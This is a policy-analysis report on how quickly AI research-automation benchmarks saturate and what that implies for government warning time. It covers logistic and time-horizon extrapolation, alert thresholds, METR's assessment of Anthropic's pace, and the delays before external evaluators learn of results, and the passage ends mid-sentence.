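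MLE-bench's medal cut-offs come from human results, but the overall score can't be compared directly with a person's medal record. *When Agents Train Algorithms* explains that Kaggle gives no medals in some types of competition, whereas agents on MLE-bench can earn one in all of them. A score of 100% would mean reaching medal standard in 75 very different competitions, which few people could do.

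In October 2024 the best agent on *MLE-Bench* earned medals in 16.9% of the competitions (the leaderboard lists this result as 17.1%). The best score on the leaderboard reached 31.6% in May 2025 and 36.4% in mid-September, a gain of 19 points in the eleven months since October 2024. It then rose faster, by 25 points in under four months, to 61.3% on 5 January 2026.

Scores rose because of better scaffolds as well as new models. An agent called Famou-Agent scored 43.6% in October 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its second version scored 59.6% in late December with the same model and the same 24-hour limit, so a better scaffold alone apparently added 16 points in eleven weeks. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a more controlled comparison, found a smaller effect. Improving how an agent searches through possible solutions raised its medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on the 22 easiest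 competitions.

The latest score is less certain than the first. Clark gives 64.4% for February 2026, from a Gemini 3 agent. A copy of the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard from around that time lists 61.3% as the best result by an agent not known to have used test answers accidentally left in the data. Another agent, Disarray, scored 77.8%, but its makers acknowledge using leaked answers. The benchmark's list of known faults includes four competitions with such leaks. Even without medals in those four, Disarray would score about 72%, so its result can't be dismissed entirely unless there are other leaks.

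OpenAI knows about these faults but has put off fixing them until a second version, because changing the tasks would invalidate the existing scores. The Princeton team did correct CORE-Bench's grading, which made its final score more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones.

MLE-bench had not saturated by February 2026. The best agents without known leaks earned medals about 80% of the time on the easiest competitions, but only 42% on the hardest. The benchmark was still useful for comparing models in April, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 30 of the competitions and found that it beat its predecessor. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues would count MLE-bench as saturated. Its default formula gives about 0.8 for the five best agents without known leaks, because it treats 75 tasks as too few to separate a score of 51% from one of 61%. The room for improvement on the hard competitions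 is better evidence, and by that measure MLE-bench lasted 16 months or more, though newer models may have used up much of that room since.

### RE-Bench and PaperBench

In late 2024, *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, directly measured how researchers do on the same tasks as AI agents under the same conditions. CORE-Bench and MLE-bench provide little evidence on this. METR, the evaluator behind RE-Bench, built seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip or training the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, with the same resources as the agents. They scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's own solution in 24%.

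Whether the agents beat the experts depended on how much time both had:

- With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts.
- With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead.
- With 32 hours, spread over several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

Agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most were poor, but a few were excellent. On the chip-programming task, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a better solution than any of the nine experts who tried it.

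When RE-Bench was released, models had already passed its human baseline with a two-hour limit but had plenty of room to improve with a 32-hour limit, so how long the benchmark lasts by that measure depends on the time allowed. Several of its tasks also have no obvious top score, because someone may always find a way to make the code run faster, so it is hard to say what saturation would mean. RE-Bench is better suited to ruling out a danger. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, they probably can't automate the experts' work.

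PaperBench, released in April 2025, has a harder version of CORE-Bench's task because agents don't get the original code. Starace and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on a three-paper subset, compared with a human baseline of 41.4% on the same papers.

An AI judge grades the attempts because a human expert can need tens of hours to grade one. The judge's accuracy was 0.83, where 1 means full agreement with human graders. That is good enough to tell a score of 20% from one of 40%, but what happened with CORE-Bench suggests that grading errors could matter much more when scores are close to the maximum.

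A cheaper version of PaperBench checks whether the code looks right without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on that version, but Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on the two versions. High scores on the cheaper version therefore can't show that the full benchmark has saturated. The full benchmark has also become less prominent. In April 2026, OpenAI listed four tests of whether GPT-5.5 could help to improve AI and did not include PaperBench.

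### Benchmarks with plenty of headroom

When PostTrainBench came out in March 2026, scores were far below its reference point of 51.1%, the score of the developers' official versions. But scores had been rising quickly from one model to the next. Rank and colleagues measured 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025), 17.1% for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and 23.2% for Opus 4.6. The best score rose by just under ten more points between March and November 2026.

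PostTrainBench's overall score combines seven tests on which results differ widely. The small models that Opus 4.6 trained averaged 75.9% on calling software functions, not far below the official versions' 85.0%. On creative writing they averaged 7.8%, against 70.2%. On graduate-level science questions, almost all the agents' models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Function calling may therefore soon stop contributing to gains in the overall score, while writing still leaves a great deal of room for improvement.

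PostTrainBench's release date is also uncertain, because *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 version with five tests instead of seven. Counting from that version would make the benchmark several months older.

AIRS-Bench came out in February 2026 with 20 machine-learning tasks from 17 papers, including predicting the properties of molecules and solving mathematical word problems. The agent gets 24 hours on one chip and no starter code, and Lupidi and colleagues compare its result with the best published human result. Agents beat the human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The average score was 24.1%, on a scale where 0% is the worst valid result from any agent and 100% is the best human result.

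That scale is stricter than it sounds. It first converts each result s according to its distance from a perfect one:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect result|

It then compares the converted values:

score = [φ(agent) − φ(worst)] / [φ(best human) − φ(worst)]

On this scale, improving from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as improving from 99% to 99.9%, because both cut errors by a factor of ten. For the word problems, the human result is the best published accuracy, 94.2%. If the worst agent got 20% right and another got 80%, the second agent would cover 81% of the distance from the worst agent to the human result on a linear scale, but only 53% on this one.

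AIRS-Bench may have had less headroom than its average score of 24.1% suggests. That average covers 14 agents, including weak ones, and counts the roughly 40% of runs without a valid result as zero. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were also old or small for early 2026. A stronger model might have scored much higher, so the low score is weak evidence that the benchmark will last.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested newer models and still found low scores. They took five recent papers, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to devise a method that beat the existing ones. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the removed method. The agent could therefore sometimes do excellent work, but not reliably. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 had a similar problem.

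Several other tests are too new, or have too few published results, to have a lifetime:

- Kenia and colleagues (2026), in *ReX-MLE*, gave agents competitions in medical imaging. Most of their entries ranked at the very bottom compared with those of human experts.
- Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, test whether agents can build a complete system for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They argue that existing tests of post-training are too easy to pass by simply training on examples.
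- OpenAI has a private set of 20 problems that each held up one of its own major projects for at least a day. In April 2026 the best of three models solved 5.8%.

OpenAI's private set might last longer than the others because it uses real problems that took a team of experts more than a day to solve. But outsiders can't inspect it, so a government would have to rely on OpenAI's account of when models saturated it.

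### A range of lifetimes, but no reliable average

The table puts the main cases together. The months run from a benchmark's release to the latest score shown.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Best score at release | Human baseline | Latest score | Months | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixing software problems | Late 2023 | About 2% | None | 93.9% (April 2026) | About 30 | Yes |
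| CORE-Bench (hard tasks) | Rerunning a paper's code | September 2024 | 21.5% | None | 95.5% (December 2025) | 14.5 | Yes |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle competitions | October 2024 | 16.9% | Medal cut-offs | 64.4% (February 2026) | 16 | Not by then |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering | Late 2024 | Half the experts' score at 32 hours | 71 expert attempts | Not established | – | Not established |
| PaperBench | Rebuilding a paper without its code | April 2025 | 21.0% | 41.4% on three papers | Not established | – | Not established |
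| AIRS-Bench | Beating published results | February 2026 | 24.1% (average of all agents) | Best published result | Not established | – | Not at release |
| PostTrainBench | Post-training small models | March 2026 | 23.2% | 51.1% (official versions) | 32.9% (November 2026) | 8 | No |

The two benchmarks that models have already saturated suggest a lifetime of roughly one to two and a half years. MLE-bench could fall within that range or last longer. The range is consistent with the one to four years that popular language benchmarks have lasted, but its upper end is less certain because none of these research benchmarks is much more than three years old.

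An average would be misleading. CORE-Bench and the original SWE-bench lasted about 22 months on average, but replacing the original with SWE-bench Verified lowers the average to about 16 months. Both averages leave out every benchmark that hasn't saturated yet.

The lifetimes of the seven benchmarks aren't independent, because they overlap and the same few models produced many of the scores. Opus 4.5 saturated CORE-Bench, led the SWE-bench leaderboard a few months later, and appears in the results for PostTrainBench and ResearchGym. If 2025 was an unusually fast year for coding agents, it shortened several lifetimes at once. The seven benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence than seven from separate periods would.

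A benchmark's starting score doesn't help governments much in predicting how long it will last. CORE-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and PostTrainBench all started between 16% and 24%. After about 14 months, CORE-Bench was solved, while MLE-bench stood at 56%.

### Clark's forecast

In May 2026 Clark used these curves as evidence for a forecast. He put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor, at 60% or more by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model weaker than the best might train its successor from start to finish.

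Clark thinks that most AI progress comes from making a working system bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), are rare. If so, AI could automate much of the field through engineering and routine experiments, even without being very creative. He uses SWE-bench, CORE-Bench, MLE-bench, PostTrainBench and METR's time horizons to show how quickly AI has improved at this kind of work.

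He adds a test from Anthropic that has no fixed ceiling, in which the model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast in November, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Results like these can keep rising after percentage scores no longer can, though it is hard to say how much a 52-fold speed-up on one small program helps a company's research.

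Some of Clark's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. On PostTrainBench, the base models score 7.5% without post-training, and the official versions, post-trained by human developers, score 51.1%. The best agent in March reached 23.2%, which is 36% of the human developers' improvement, whereas Clark writes that agents achieve about half. The later score of 27.9% is 47% of that improvement, which is closer to his description. Clark also leaves out AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym, which came out three months before his essay and on which agents did much worse.

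Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. This is reasonable if the flaws differ, because a leak in one benchmark and a bad grader in another are unlikely to produce the same rise in scores on every benchmark. The trend is less reliable if the benchmarks share a flaw. Wijk and colleagues warn that their tasks are smaller than real research projects, with clearer goals and quicker feedback, and much the same is true of the four benchmarks on Clark's list. Rising scores on all four would be evidence that AI is getting better at short, well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

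Using the curves to date the automation of AI research also requires an assumption about how much work remains after the benchmarks saturate. CORE-Bench had already been solved when Clark wrote, and he did not think that AI research had been automated. Someone who accepts all his figures could still choose 2027 or 2035, depending on that assumption. The 60% is Clark's own judgment of how far engineering skill alone can take AI research, not a calculation from the scores.

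## Turning a lifetime into an estimate of warning time

A benchmark's lifetime is counted from its release, but a government that waits for a model to reach an alert level before acting has only the time between that point and saturation. CORE-Bench lasted 14.5 months, and its best score at release was 21.5%. A government with an alert level of 50% would therefore have had less than 14.5 months of warning.

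Two simple methods, one based on scores and the other on task length, estimate the time until a benchmark stops registering progress. That time serves here as a stand-in for warning time.

### The S-shaped curve

The best scores on a benchmark often trace an S over time. At first models solve only a few easy tasks. Then they become good enough for the bulk of the tasks, and the score climbs quickly. Near the top only the hardest or faultiest tasks remain, so the score levels off. The usual formula for such an S is the logistic curve, which turns into a straight line if one plots the "logit" of the score:

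logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the score as a fraction, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of solving a task. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. A score of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0. If the logit rises by r each month, the time from the alert level a to the saturation level b is

T = [logit(b) − logit(a)] / r

CORE-Bench's two end points give r:

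1. The final score of 95.5% means odds of about 21 to 1, and a logit of 3.06.
2. The starting score of 21.5% means odds of about 0.27 to 1, and a logit of −1.30.
3. The difference is about 4.35. Over 14.5 months, that makes r about 0.30 a month, so the odds of solving a task grew by about 35% a month.

An alert at 50% would then leave 3.06 / 0.30, or about 10 months. An alert at 80% would leave (3.06 − 1.39) / 0.30, or about 5.6 months, less than two-fifths of the benchmark's lifetime.

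The warning time also depends on the saturation level, b, which must be below 100% because a score of 100% has an infinite logit. With the alert at 50% and the same r, the warning time is 7.3 months if b is 90% and 15.3 months if b is 99%. Scores need adjusting first if models can get some answers right by guessing or if the test contains faulty questions. On one benchmark, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the score, then divides by the difference between the highest possible score and the guessing rate. On MMLU, with a guessing rate of 25% and a highest possible score of about 93%, GPT-4's 86.4% would become 90%.

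*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as models' general capability rises, and uses that curve to forecast results on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. There is little evidence for the logistic over other shapes, though. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares three curves on the record scores of several benchmarks: the logistic, a straight line, and the Gompertz curve, an S that levels off more slowly. The logistic fits best on MMLU and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it barely beats the Gompertz curve on either. The choice makes little difference for CORE-Bench. Drawn through the same two end points, a Gompertz curve leaves about 11 months of warning after an alert at 50%, and a straight line leaves about nine.

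### How CORE-Bench really moved

The dated scores on *CORE-Bench Hard* fit none of these curves well. The logistic curve reaches 55% by February 2025, when the best model scored 37.8%, and 88% by August, when the best model scored 51.1%. The score then nearly doubled in four months, so the smooth curve overstates the warning from an alert at 50% by about six months. An alert at 80% would have given less than one month of warning, because Opus 4.5 passed 80% and saturated the benchmark in the same run.

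Corrected grading explains part of the difference. If the end point is the automatic score of 77.8% instead of the hand-checked 95.5%, r falls to about 0.18 and the curve predicts seven months of warning after an alert at 50%, which is still three months too many.

A real planner would have done much worse, because the curve above uses a final score that nobody knew in advance. In August 2025 the planner would have had the starting score of 21.5% and the new score of 51.1%, eleven months apart. Those two points give an r of about 0.12 and predict that 95.5% was about 25 months away, when it was actually four months away.

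Scores jump because companies release new models every few months, and because a better scaffold can bring out ability that a model already had. A single release can pass 60%, 70% and 80% at once, whereas a smooth curve would pass them at different times. If a government sets several alert levels close together, they may all go off on the same day.

### Estimating from task length

Time horizons offer another route to an estimate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works:

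1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

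logit(p) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the task's length in human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much the logit falls each time the length doubles. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model itself usually works for less than two hours. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the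 work, so an employee who knew the project might have finished sooner.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent doublings have been faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

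If the doubling time D stays constant, the time left after an alert is

T = D × log₂(Hmax / H₀)

H₀ is the time horizon at which the government wants its alert, and Hmax is the longest horizon the benchmark can measure. The logarithm is the number of doublings between them, which is five if H₀ is one hour and Hmax is 32 hours.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | From 1 hour to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
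| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 35 months |
| 6.1 months | Greenblatt, 2024 | 30 months |
| 4.4 months | Greenblatt, early to mid-2025 | 22 months |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 18 months |

Making the longest tasks twice as long adds only one doubling time of warning. An extra year of warning requires tasks ten times as long if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and just over three times as long if it is seven months. Longer tasks are expensive to build because people have to attempt them first. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, which means about 128 hours of skilled work for a 32-hour task and 1,280 hours for a 320-hour task.

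How long a new benchmark lasts also depends on what models can already do. With the best models at 27 hours, a benchmark whose longest tasks take 32 hours would be saturated in less than a month at the current pace. To last 18 months from today, a benchmark would need tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person.

The longest horizon a benchmark can measure is usually shorter than its longest task. METR's previous hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, but in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so almost one doubling of the apparent range, from 16 to 30 hours, was unusable.

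That warning also allows a rough test of the formula. Going from one hour in March 2025 to METR's limit of 16 hours takes four doublings. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, this should have taken 28 months, but METR posted its warning after 14.

### What could throw the task-length estimate off

The formula treats every doubling as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by letting difficulty rise with task length in whatever pattern fitted best. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. An alert set at one hour is above that range, but one set at five minutes might be followed by two or three very quick doublings.

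Human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of warning at the current pace. The error cancels out if it affects H₀ and Hmax equally, because the formula uses only their ratio, but not if a government takes H₀ from METR's chart and Hmax from another benchmark whose makers timed different people.

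The two methods can also check each other. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about the same length, each doubling of the time horizon raises the logit of the score by β, so

r = β / D

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average β of about 0.6 on METR's tasks. With a doubling time of 4.4 months, roughly the pace of 2025, r would be about 0.14 a month. CORE-Bench's r was 0.30, more than twice that. The new scaffold and the corrected grading account for some of the difference. CORE-Bench may also have a higher β, as METR found for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. If so, models need a smaller gain in ability to go from solving few of its tasks to solving most of them. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in length should require a larger gain, because models solve the short tasks long before the long ones.

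### Choosing the alert level

A low alert level gives more warning but risks a false alarm, an alert after which the capability does not arrive for years, if at all. The table shows how much warning three alert levels would have given on CORE-Bench, counting from the release of the first model to reach each level.

| Alert level | First model to reach it | Warning by the smooth curve | Actual time to saturation |
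|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 13 months | About 9 months |
| 50% | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 10 months | About 4 months |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.6 months | Less than a month |

Acting at 30% would have given a government extra months of warning, but little evidence to show a sceptical legislature. A model at that level fails to rerun most of the papers, though people can do so fairly easily.

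Chance can also set off an alert. Each of the 45 tasks on CORE-Bench's leaderboard is worth 2.2 points. Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% by solving 23 tasks, and solving one fewer would have left it below 50%. Its other four entries, which used different scaffolds or reasoning budgets, scored between 33% and 42%. An alert set at 50% would therefore have depended on one task in one run. When developers and researchers test dozens of combinations of model and scaffold, one may well cross the threshold by luck.

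Requiring a second model to confirm the result would prevent some of these false alarms, but it would delay the warning. On CORE-Bench, the next model above 50% was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, so the government would have lost about half of its four months. Repeating the run with the same model would be much quicker. The run that produced Opus 4.1's best score cost about $412, so ten repeats would cost only about $4,000.

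The trade-off is easier to calculate with time horizons. If a benchmark can measure horizons of up to 32 hours, an alert at eight hours leaves two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. An alert at one hour leaves five doublings, or 18 months. Halving the alert level gains as much time as doubling the length of the longest tasks, and it doesn't require building new ones. But a lower level also triggers alerts about models that can do an hour's work but not a day's.

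The timing of an alert also depends on the success rate it requires. A government might want an alert only when a model succeeds on 80% of tasks of a given length. With a β of 0.6, going from 50% to 80% takes about 2.3 doublings, so this alert would come about eight months later at the current pace. Chance successes would trigger the stricter alert less often, but a company that can run an agent many times and check the results may benefit long before the agent is 80% reliable.

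How many false alarms a government can tolerate depends on what an alert triggers. A few false alarms do little harm if they only oblige a company to answer questions, but even one that halts a training run could destroy political support for the whole system.

### Planning on the short end

At the doubling times in the table above, the five doublings from one hour to 32 hours would take between 18 and 35 months, with a middle estimate of about 26. A government measure that takes two years would be ready in time on the middle estimate but six months late on the shortest. If the middle estimate is fair, there is about a 50% chance that the doublings will take less time, so a government that plans only for that estimate has roughly even odds of being late.

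Preparing too late is also harder to correct than preparing too early, because a government can usually delay or loosen a measure but can't recover lost months. This is the main reason to check first whether a measure would be ready in time if the short estimate is right.

The estimate for MLE-bench, the set of old Kaggle competitions, depends heavily on the period used to measure r. The benchmark's best score without known leaks rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 61.3% in January 2026, which gives an r of about 0.14 a month. From mid-September 2025, the rate was about twice that. Rising from 50% to 95.5%, the final score on CORE-Bench, would take 22 months at the average rate and 11 months at the recent one.

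Forecasters who follow the field closely still get surprised. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. At the long-run pace, horizons would have taken seven months from Opus 4.5 to reach an alert threshold of ten hours, but they took two and a half.

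By November, though, the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to her original median. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but her forecast for the whole year now looks better than it did in March. Progress over a year may be fairly predictable even when the date of a particular jump is not, and a government's alert depends on that date.

The middle estimate is still useful because it suggests how long an early measure may have to stay in place before the capability arrives, and so how much it is likely to cost. A government that plans only for the short end of the range could also give up on every law that takes a long time to prepare, including laws that would probably be ready in time.

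### Objections to extrapolation

Both formulas assume that progress continues at a constant rate, and Epoch AI's work on acceleration gives reason to doubt this. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. The best predictor for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

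The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such tight conditions, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

A planner can account for a single past acceleration by fitting the trend only to recent models. Continuing acceleration is harder to account for. Epoch AI found that several curves with ever-faster growth predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, so a planner can't tell from the data which to use. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the five doublings would take just under 15 months instead of 18.

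Some newer evidence suggests that the pace has picked up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to three times. A 20-month warning calculated at the earlier pace would shrink to about ten months, with a range of roughly seven to 15. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months may also already include part of the speed-up, so applying both could count that part twice.

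Relying on easily checked tasks has the opposite effect. METR's main tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which makes them easy to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. For the same models, at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from scores on Epoch's index, so the ratios depend partly on that conversion.

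A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, models would reach a given task length in company work about 18 months later than on the benchmark, at the current pace, giving the government that much more time. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would add more time. METR, writing about benchmarks in general, says it doesn't know whether real tasks lag by a constant factor or improve at a different rate. It found that horizons in software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months, but that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. If AI research depended on a skill that improved that slowly, five doublings would take more than eight years. A government can't count on that delay, because developers might find ways to train models on the slow skills too.

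Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian list among the critics of METR's chart, raises a deeper objection, that capability scores have no natural scale. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes of horizon measured ability, that one update would have added more ability than all the AI research before it. Lewis finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every six-point gain in the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes. The same results can therefore look like steady progress or explosive growth, depending on whether they are plotted as tasks completed or as minutes of horizon.

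Lewis offers another explanation for the acceleration in 2024. METR's test combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the longer ones may separate models more sharply. Models improving at a constant rate would then seem to speed up when they reached the longer tasks. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time and could have had a similar effect on Epoch's index. If he is right, the measures that show acceleration don't independently confirm one another. He calls this explanation far from conclusive, and WeirdML's steady trend is consistent with both his explanation and Epoch's.

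Changing the scale affects forecasts, but not the dates on which models reached past scores. In August 2025, fitting a logistic curve to CORE-Bench's scores would have given a forecast of 25 months until saturation, while a straight line would have given about 16. Neither scale was obviously right, and both forecasts were far too long.

The objection is more serious if a government treats a score as a measure of how much AI research a model can do. A model that is halfway up a benchmark, on any scale, isn't necessarily halfway to automating research. A government can partly avoid this problem by defining the capability it fears as an observable event, such as an agent completing a month-long research project without help. It would still have to guess the date in advance, but it could tell when the event had happened.

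## Delays between a model reaching a score and a government learning of it

A warning starts on the day a model first reaches the alert level, even if nobody outside the company knows about it. Four delays can then use up part of the warning:

1. The company uses the model internally before releasing it.
2. Outside evaluators need access to the model or the company's data, and time to study them.
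3. Nobody may yet have found the scaffold or settings that bring out the model's best score.
4. Officials have to notice the result and work out what it means.

The evidence on how long these delays last is patchy, and most of it comes from one company, Anthropic, in the second half of 2026.

### Internal use before release

AI companies first use new models for their own research. According to Anthropic figures cited in Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

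Leaving out internal models can hide a change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the latest internal models makes the acceleration much harder to dispute and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

None of these sources gives a typical time between the end of training and release. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and calls it hopelessly inadequate. From day 15, the company could use the model for that research for weeks or months before anyone outside the company sees a score.

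This delay matters because automated AI research takes place inside the company, so the danger can begin before a model is released. A government that learns of the alert late has less warning before the capability arrives.

Even a company's own scores lag behind its research. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a new model's score partly reflects research done before the run began. Anthropic has also been late to notice changes of pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened.

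Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first round of training, is available sooner. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, a month after OpenAI published its own, and noted that companies rarely share such data. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at writing code. A government watching only the loss could miss gains on the tasks that research-automation benchmarks contain.

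### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a good idea of how long a thorough outside evaluation takes. It was published on 5 November 2026, and the work took just over 12 weeks from the first day to publication, not counting any time spent arranging access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage.

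The data covered both released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was also there by invitation (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

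METR estimates that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence for this is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
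| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure.

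METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

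Outsiders can't follow the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps:

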